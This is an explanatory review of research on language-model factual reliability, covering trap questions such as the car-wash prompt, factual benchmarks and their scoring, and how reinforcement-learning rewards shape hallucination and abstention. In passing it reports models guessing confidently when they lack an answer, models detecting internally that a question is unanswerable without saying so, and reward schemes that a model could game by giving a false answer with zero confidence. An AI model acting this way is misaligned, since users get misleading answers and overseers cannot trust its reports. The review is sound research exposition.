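A model that treats the presence of the car as a requirement should favour driving to the car wash equally strongly at every distance. None did. In all seven models, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both destinations. The car wash only lowered the curve by a roughly constant amount:

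$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The average shift $\delta$ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, so the need for the car reduced the odds of walking by a factor of about 7 to 24,000. This contradicts the assumption that the rest of the prompt has no effect on the balance, but it supports the broader idea that influences compete. At 100 metres, six of the seven models still preferred walking, and they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The models answered without a reasoning trace, so these results do not show how they would decide after working through the problem.

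OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the exception and correctly chose driving, although it handled the requirement the same way as the other models. Its preference for walking was weak even for coffee 10 metres away, with a score of 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to change its answer to driving.

A test made up only of such traps may therefore give a model credit for a habit. If it usually recommends driving, it will get the car-wash question right whether or not it has considered the car. To separate the two, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. The added requirement applies in one version and not in the other, as when someone goes to the car wash only to buy a gift card. Human raters checked that each edit reversed the best choice. The measure is the difference between how often a model takes the more demanding option when it is needed and how often it does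 so when it is not:

| | Chosen when needed | Chosen when not needed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models tested made more errors by imposing a requirement that did not apply than by missing one that did. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every trap question correctly but ranked fourth when both versions counted. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because agreement among the same raters determined which questions were kept.

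TrapQA's everyday questions have no such counterparts, so its error rates cannot be used to tell how many of the right answers came from considering the requirement. The same doubt applies to instructions that seem to fix the problem. Jo's 85% might reflect a stronger tendency to recommend driving, since that experiment had no case where walking was right. Li and colleagues tested four models with three kinds of prompt, one of which asked the model to list the necessary conditions first. Only one of the 12 combinations gave a statistically reliable improvement, and it was small.

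Recent models still show the original failure. Across the ten models, accuracy was 73% when something had to be physically present at the destination, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time.

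## What factual benchmarks show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models and track progress. Scores on the best-known factual benchmarks have risen quickly, but their meaning depends on how the designers chose the questions and how heavily they penalized wrong answers. Most of these tests are closed-book and record only the final answer, so researchers can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model never stored the fact or failed to recall it.

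### Questions chosen because models fail them

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether text predictors repeat the false things people commonly write. Its 817 questions concern popular misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. An answer counted as truthful if it avoided stating a falsehood, so "I have no comment" passed. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. That could be because better predictors also learn misconceptions better. But the researchers had picked many of the questions because GPT-3, the largest model, got them wrong, which biased the comparison against it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) lists TruthfulQA among the benchmarks that modern models have saturated, meaning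 that scores are too high to tell good models apart.

Later benchmarks mostly ask about obscure facts. OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, and *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4o and Claude both got fewer than half of them right. Haas and colleagues at Google found wrong reference answers in SimpleQA and a lot of repetition, including 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Their cleaned-up version, SimpleQA Verified, has 1,000 questions. One asks which university gave David Hibbett a bachelor's degree, and another asks how many games Matija Radović played for a college basketball team in the 2017–18 season.

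Both versions sort responses into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The main score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two proportions: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among those the model attempted. If a model attempts a share $t$ of the questions and gets a share $c$ of all questions right, this simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{1+t}$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on SimpleQA Verified in September 2025, at 55.6%. The benchmark's scoring formula gives a model only a small incentive to abstain, because another attempt raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model at 55.6% therefore gains from any guess with a better than 28% chance of being right.

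Google's FACTS suite includes a similar closed-book test, FACTS Parametric. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the test's questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia supports every answer. Models have very probably been trained on Wikipedia, which makes the test more relevant to known facts. A wrong answer is more likely to come from a failure to store or recall the fact than from its absence in the training texts.

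FACTS Parametric includes only questions that remained difficult for models. Similarly, when Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it makes the error rate a poor guide to ordinary use, because easy questions, such as one about Australia's capital, would probably be filtered out.

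### Three measures from the same answers

AA-Omniscience puts more weight on whether a model admits ignorance. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released it in November 2025 (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. The models have no search or other tools, and they are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

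Another model grades the responses. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted responses. The benchmark has three measures:

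$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. It corresponds to a penalty of 1 for each error, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are false, because its denominator leaves out the correct answers. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 8 wrongly, and declines the other 2, its hallucination rate is 8/10, or 80%, even though it answered only 8% of the questions wrongly.

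If $A$ is the accuracy and $H$ the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then wrong answers make up $H(1-A)$ of all responses, and the net score is

$$100 \times \left[A - H(1-A)\right]$$

The table below uses this calculation for the figures that Artificial Analysis did not state, which are the wrong-answer column, the net scores of GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Haiku, and the hallucination rate of Claude Fable 5.2.

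| Model | Version of the test | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | v1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 43 |
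| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 67 |

### From 4.8 to 67 in a year

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, at the benchmark's release, all but three of 36 models gave more wrong answers than right ones. A model that declined every question would have ranked fourth by net score (right answers minus wrong ones). Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 both answered more questions correctly. Those two had equal accuracy, but GPT-5 guessed more often and scored about ten points lower. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a higher net score, because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

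The best net score then rose quickly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 33, and in June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 40 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, mainly because of higher accuracy. A later Artificial Analysis listing gives Fable 5 a score of 43. Its successor, Fable 5.1, had a record accuracy of 67.2% in September, but it also attempted more questions and gave more wrong answers, so its net score was no better than Fable 5's (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

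All these scores come from the first version of the test, so we can break down the improvement. The net score rose by nearly 39 points between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.1, with about 31 points coming from additional right answers and only about 7 from fewer wrong ones. Fable 5.1 was less likely to decline to answer when it did not have the right answer. In those cases it gave a wrong answer 73% of the time, compared with 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus.

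Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published earlier, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or mistaken. Scores on the two versions are therefore not directly comparable. But most models score lower on the new version, so an easier test is unlikely to explain why the best score is now higher.

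Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The 12-point difference is the percentage of questions it answered wrongly. It failed to give the right answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions it answered wrongly, is 12/21, or about 57%. Because both published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from about 51% to 63%. Of the questions it fully answered, it got only about 13% wrong (12 out of 91).

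These results reflect Anthropic's product as much as a single model, because Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.2 with a fallback that lets Anthropic route messages flagged by its safety filters to another model. In June, Artificial Analysis saw this happen in about 8% of tasks across all its benchmarks.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, by contrast, has a hallucination rate of 4% at its medium reasoning setting, the lowest on the list, so it gives a wrong answer to at most about one question in 25. But it recalls fewer facts than Fable 5.2, and may have learned fewer. Three settings of Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, 67, 65 and 64, so Gemini 4 Carbon cannot have scored above 64. Because it gives so few wrong answers, its accuracy can be at most about 66%, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least roughly a third of the questions.

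Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy were 65%, just below that limit, it would give 65 right answers and 1.4 wrong ones per hundred questions, compared with 79 and 12 for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 would then be the better choice as long as a wrong answer did less than about 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer did good. That would make Fable 5.2 the better choice for a pub quiz, but Gemini 4 Carbon would probably be better for questions about drug doses.

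A model can be more accurate without being better at declining questions it would get wrong. Among models with published parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the first version of the test, at 1%. A model with almost no factual knowledge can get a low rate by declining to answer nearly every question.

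The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, all of which it had previously declined. It would give no more wrong answers than before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%). The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, gives a weight of 10% to AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. The extra knowledge would add 0.10 points for accuracy and subtract 0.14 for hallucination, so the model's Intelligence Index score would fall slightly, even though its net score on AA-Omniscience would rise.

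### Telling models what an error costs

The instructions for AA-Omniscience tell models that errors are worse than abstentions, but not by how much. To see what difference scoring makes, Kalai and colleagues asked four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tested a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one. Otherwise, it abstains.

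They first asked the questions without mentioning scoring, as most benchmarks do. They then added an "open rubric", a statement of how much credit a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention would earn. In the table, the first two columns of results give the percentages of all questions answered right and wrong without the rubric. The last two give net scores, out of 100, with a rubric whose credits were equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each error.

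| Model | Right / wrong | Right / wrong with agreement check | Net score, penalty stated | Net score, penalty stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 | 61 / 9 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 | 42 / 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 | 36 / 15 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 | 34 / 20 | 14 | 17 |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also removed some correct answers, so accuracy fell by 3 to 13 points. A developer who chose by accuracy would therefore pick the less reliable system, the one without the check, in every case.

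Stating the penalty helped even without the check. GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22, because the models declined more of the questions they were likely to get wrong. They could identify some of these questions, and used that ability more when the prompt stated a penalty. They were still poor at judging when to answer. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

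When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty, the models had to give their best guess, so the researchers changed the check to have each model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. This raised accuracy by one or two points. When the prompt stated the scoring, the check improved the score at every penalty they tried, including zero, and developers no longer had to sacrifice accuracy to adopt it.

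Claude Opus 4.5 had 37% accuracy when the prompt didn't mention scoring and 46% when it told the model to guess. Its lower figure partly reflected caution. A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models shows the same thing more clearly:

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
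| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini when the models can decline to answer, but not when both have to guess. Having to guess made GPT-5-mini answer an additional 62% or so of the questions, which raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points. It had been right to hold back, since roughly nine in ten of those extra answers were wrong.

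The agreement check catches answers that vary from one attempt to the next, but it misses errors that a model repeats, such as consistently giving Sydney as Australia's capital. It also at least doubles the computation needed for an answer. Users seldom state a penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, so even a model that responds well to open rubrics has to estimate how serious an error would be in an ordinary conversation.

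### Easy questions asked sixteen times

Besides testing obscure facts, benchmarks can test whether a model gets easy things right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can solve quickly, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, and the tasks in each family require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. Google researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models, without tools.

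The usual score is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The stricter one is the chance that four attempts at each of the four prompts in a family, 16 in all, succeed. If a model gets a prompt right $c$ times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

and the family's score is the product of this figure over its four prompts. A single failure has a large effect. With five successes out of six, ordinary accuracy on a prompt is 83%, but the chance of four correct attempts is 5/15, or 33%. The whole family then scores 33% even if the model never fails on the other three prompts.

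The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. On the stricter measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2, which leads AA-Omniscience, scored 93.4% on single attempts and 73.7% on the stricter measure. Refusals and unfinished answers account for about three points of the shortfall on that measure.

The drop was much smaller than random errors would have produced, so it gives little support to the argument that small errors compound. If each attempt by GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of success, it would succeed on all 16 attempts only 70% of the time. Its actual score was 92.4% because its failures were concentrated on particular prompts. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts, and the other half came from prompts that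 it sometimes got right. In most families where a strong model failed at all, it failed on just one prompt, and different companies' models often failed on the same one. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the models rarely lack the ability and more often fail to apply it consistently.

Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position, made up 73% of the wrong answers, so most of these failures have little to do with facts or language. The nine strongest models scored 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on those with images. Longer reasoning hardly improved vision. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low lowered its score from 97.5% to 55.1% on arithmetic and rule-following but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision.

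Only three of the 136 families test whether a model recognises that something did not happen or does not exist, so the benchmark is weak evidence about factual recall. It offers some evidence about habits learned from common text. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model solved the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. These errors resemble the car-wash failure. They occurred in fewer than 1% of all attempts, even though the benchmark includes only prompts that at least one earlier model failed.

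People make such mistakes too. Individual human raters, working without tools, correctly answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final set, less than the best models scored on a single attempt. One candidate prompt asked about an event that never happened, and three of four raters named a real treaty. Kelly and colleagues did not ask people the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the stricter score.

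### Wrong reference answers, leaked questions and automated graders

As scores rise, mistakes in the benchmark account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Haas and colleagues recorded Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each stage of revising SimpleQA. The score rose from 54.0% to 58.4% as they removed questions whose sources conflicted, corrected wrong answers and accepted a reasonable range for numerical answers, so more than four points of the apparent shortfall were due to faulty questions. It then fell to 55.6% because they dropped questions that all the leading models could answer.

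Other benchmarks have had worse problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which presents a benchmark of very hard academic questions, cites an estimate that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Such mistakes especially distort the hallucination rate. If 3% of a test's reference answers were wrong, a model that knew every fact would have 97% accuracy and a 100% hallucination rate, because all its responses not marked correct would be answers that disagreed with the mistaken ones. A 3% error rate in the reference answers could account for up to a quarter of Fable 5.2's errors on AA-Omniscience.

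Models may have read the test questions during training, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and classified 13.8% of its questions as contaminated. Rewording the questions lowered the accuracy of six models by an average of 7 percentage points, and by nearly 20 points in law and ethics. Some of that drop may have occurred because the reworded questions were harder to understand.

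Because SimpleQA is public, a model may have memorised its questions and answers in training. Such a model does have the facts, but perhaps only in the test's wording, like the models that memorised biographies and could not answer questions about them. A high score could therefore overstate how well a model recalls facts in other wordings. Artificial Analysis and Google keep most of their newer questions private for this reason. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, the average difference between 86 models' scores on the public and private questions was only 0.2 points at launch. This shows that the public sample was representative, but it can't rule out later contamination from training on the public questions.

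Even private questions become less useful as models improve. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, found that models now reach near-maximum scores within months on some tests that designers expected to last for years. Replacing the questions keeps a benchmark difficult but makes new scores hard to compare with old ones, as happened with AA-Omniscience after less than a year.

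Grading is another source of error because most of these benchmarks use one model to judge another. Haas and colleagues had the original SimpleQA grader mark the same responses ten times, with its output made more random, and then read the cases where its verdicts varied most. These included approximate numbers and polite refusals. For example, one model replied that the television series *Severance* never gives the exact number of years a character spent in a department, and the grader was inconsistent about whether that counted as an attempt. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which gives confident guesses another advantage.

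Graders can also be too strict. One example in the original AA-Omniscience instructions marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version "1.5.0". Another treats a response as not attempted because the model said it didn't know, even though it then named the right philosopher as one of two possibilities. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the answers that a Gemini model had marked wrong, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct. That suggests few right answers were marked wrong, but the review did not cover wrong answers that the grader had accepted.

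## How reinforcement learning changes factual reliability

Developers use right-or-wrong scores to measure models on benchmarks, and also as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the scores change how the models behave. Most of this training uses outcome rewards, which depend only on the final answer. Several experiments have found that outcome rewards make models state more falsehoods, and others have reversed the effect by changing what earns a reward.

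### How a score changes a model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, each with its own reasoning trace.
2. A grader gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for the group.
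4. It raises the probability of every token in the answers that beat the average, and lowers the probability of every token in the others.

The size of the change depends on a number called the advantage. For answer $i$ in a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, explain that an older method, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how good an answer is. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average. It also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and developers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

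If two of eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Other groups of eight give these values:

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
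| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a rare correct answer much more strongly than a common one. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question, so a model that always named Sydney as Australia's capital would keep doing so.

Li and Ng prove a general version of this last point and offer it as one reason reinforcement learning leads to hallucination. They also argue that training is unstable when right answers are rare, and that a model has to keep its output fairly random to find them. They are right about the instability, since the typical fluctuation in the training signal is about ten times its average when a model is right 1% of the time. But these arguments mostly explain why training might fail to correct an error, not why it would add new ones. The point about randomness is also hard to reconcile with several studies in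 Hu and colleagues' survey of reasoning models. Those studies found that reinforcement learning makes a model's output less varied.

A more direct explanation is that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, including the tokens of the reasoning trace. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) give the example of a model that places Mount Everest in Arizona and puts its height at 3,000 metres in its trace, retracts both claims, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". Because the final answer is right, training makes the whole text more probable, including the false claims.

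Comparing answers within the group gives some protection. Suppose two of eight answers are right, and the Arizona claim appears in one right answer and three wrong ones. The pushes add up to 1.73 − 3 × 0.58, or roughly zero. But if the claim appears only in a trace that ends correctly, nothing offsets the reward.

### False statements that earn a reward

To find out whether models really memorise such statements, Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. Some runs used trivia questions. Others used questions about articles and stories that the models had first studied through further next-token training. From traces that ended in a right answer, the researchers extracted false statements and turned each into a multiple-choice question with the false statement among the options. They then measured how often the model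 chose it before and after the update that rewarded it:

$$m = \text{average recall at later checkpoints} - \text{recall just before the update}$$

The models' recall of the rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 for false statements they had made about questions not used in training. The increase appeared in all six models and lasted through a second pass over the training questions. A penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the increase by only about half a percentage point.

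On the trivia questions, models memorised false statements they had retracted almost exactly as strongly as those they had not. The effect was generally largest on questions that a model rarely got right. This is expected from the table of advantages, where the only successful answer out of eight is reinforced seven times as strongly as each successful answer when seven out of eight succeed.

Models also rejected the rewarded falsehoods less often. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", models correctly chose it an average of 7.23 percentage points less often after the reward. One Qwen model's rate fell from 41.6% to 24.0% on the stories.

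Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that an increase of about five points in a multiple-choice test does not mean that a model will state the falsehood unprompted in conversation, but they also found that the probability of writing the false statement after the question rose. Training should make false statements from traces that ended in wrong answers less likely, but neither of their two sets includes such statements, so the results do not show whether a model ends up with more false beliefs overall. The same training also raised accuracy on new questions, by about 3 points for trivia and 9 for the stories. Between about a quarter and a half of the sentences in the traces contained a false statement, which is often enough for the effect to matter, though much larger models may make fewer of them.

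*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in small models that answer from a supplied document. On questions about news stories, 67% of one model's answers agreed with the document, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. Training on the final answer alone made the traces worse. When the researchers wrote new questions about the unsupported statements, two models answered 59% and 49% of them incorrectly. These error rates are inflated because the researchers kept the hardest of five candidate questions each time.

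The obvious remedy is to grade the steps too. Li and Ng use an automatic checker to compare each sentence of the trace with reference documents, and reverse the sign of the advantage where the two conflict. In an answer with an advantage of 1.73, a sentence that contradicts the evidence gets −1.73, while the rest of the answer keeps 1.73. They report fewer hallucinations and better mathematics in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Atmakuru and Goyal argue that a model that proposes an idea, finds it false and drops it has reasoned well, and that penalizing every false sentence might discourage it from trying out ideas at all.

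### Answering the unanswerable

Outcome rewards also affect whether a model replies "I don't know" when it has no answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used PPO instead of GRPO to train four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They then tested the models on problems with no solution, often because an essential number was missing. The prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of the unanswerable word problems in one test. After training, it gave that reply to 8%, and two of the other models never did.

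The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The same Qwen model now declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all the aliens are, even though the training problems were all mathematical. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell modestly, from 90% to 85%.

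Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their tests can't establish this for facts, because every factual question they asked was unanswerable. A model that had learned to decline everything except mathematics would get the same score. A question that nobody can answer also differs from one whose answer this particular model lacks, such as a stranger's birthday. On answerable problems, wrong answers and declining both received zero reward, so the model could still gain by guessing.

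*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, for example because they rest on a false premise or leave out essential information. In one, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting one of them reason at greater length improved its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

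That comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning, because developers made both reasoning models by fine-tuning them on written reasoning. So Kirichenko and colleagues also examined Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during instruction tuning and preference tuning. It then declined after reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check.

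The models often seemed to detect the problem, since their traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than their answers, which tended to be definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not indicate this in their output. In AbstentionBench, an instruction describing when to abstain helped both reasoning and ordinary models, so the training had not destroyed the ability to abstain.

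### Reasoning that overturns a right answer

One Qwen3 model was asked which country administers Christmas Island. It correctly answered "Australia" when it replied at once, but when it reasoned first, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, measured how often this happens by running Qwen3 models of several sizes on the same trivia questions with reasoning on and off.

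| Model size (parameters) | Right without reasoning | Reasoning corrected the answer | Reasoning spoiled the answer | Right with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 65.1% |

Reasoning helped on balance at every model size, as it did in the earlier experiments that switched it on and off. But with reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model got about one in seven of the questions it had answered correctly without it wrong. Some of these reversals would occur between any two attempts, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The reasoning traces that went wrong often contained phrases of doubt such as "But wait", which suggests that reasoning led the model to reject a fact it could recall.

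Ordinary GRPO does little about this, because it compares reasoned answers only with each other. Wang and colleagues propose MARGO, which puts six answers with reasoning and two without into each group of eight. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Suppose both direct answers are right but only three of the six reasoned ones are. The average reward is then 0.25. Before division by the standard deviation, a right reasoned answer has an advantage of 0.75 and a wrong one −1.25. If the group contained only the six reasoned answers, the average would be zero and these values would be 1 and −1. On questions the model can answer directly, MARGO therefore gives it less credit for right reasoned answers and a larger penalty for wrong ones.

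After this training, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 27.9% after ordinary GRPO on the same questions. Qwen3-4B rose from 22.8% to 25.5% and turned fewer of its correct direct answers into wrong ones. Its performance on mathematics did not decline. The gain depended on training with questions where the two modes gave clearly different results. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B barely improved.

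MARGO still treats declining to answer as a failure. It makes models slightly more accurate, but doesn't reward them for abstaining on the 70% or more of these questions that they still fail.

### Paying for abstention and honest confidence

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the reward itself by training the same models with GRPO under two different rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining. The other was the same except that it gave 0 for abstaining.

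If a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-way reward gives both −1, so both advantages are zero and the model doesn't learn which is better. With the three-way reward, the average is −0.5, and the advantages are 1 for abstaining and −1 for the wrong answer. In larger groups, the three-way reward gives abstentions a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. The model should therefore learn to answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong, which is also the sensible rule for guessing when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains.

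The table shows averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without being given any documents. The last two columns can be calculated from the other two.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
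| Llama 3.1 8B, three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-way reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three-way reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

The two-way reward made both models answer almost everything, and their answers were about as unreliable as before. The three-way reward removed most of the wrong answers, but it also lowered accuracy by 1 point for Llama and 4 points for Qwen. About 40% of the remaining answers were still wrong, which is a large improvement, but few people would call such a model reliable.

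Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning in this experiment. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama to reproduce the right answers token by token, it answered 75.2% of the test questions wrong, more than after reinforcement learning with either reward. They also fine-tuned it to write "I don't know" for every training question it had failed in all 256 attempts. It then got 33.5% of the test questions wrong and only 19.9% right, so it had lost many answers it could have given.

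A model can also state how confident it is and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to give an answer together with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states a probability of $q$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Because $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also maximizes its expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

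Some penalties for misplaced confidence lack this property. If a logarithmic penalty replaced the square, the model could do better by giving an answer it knew to be false and stating zero confidence in it. That answer would earn 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average.

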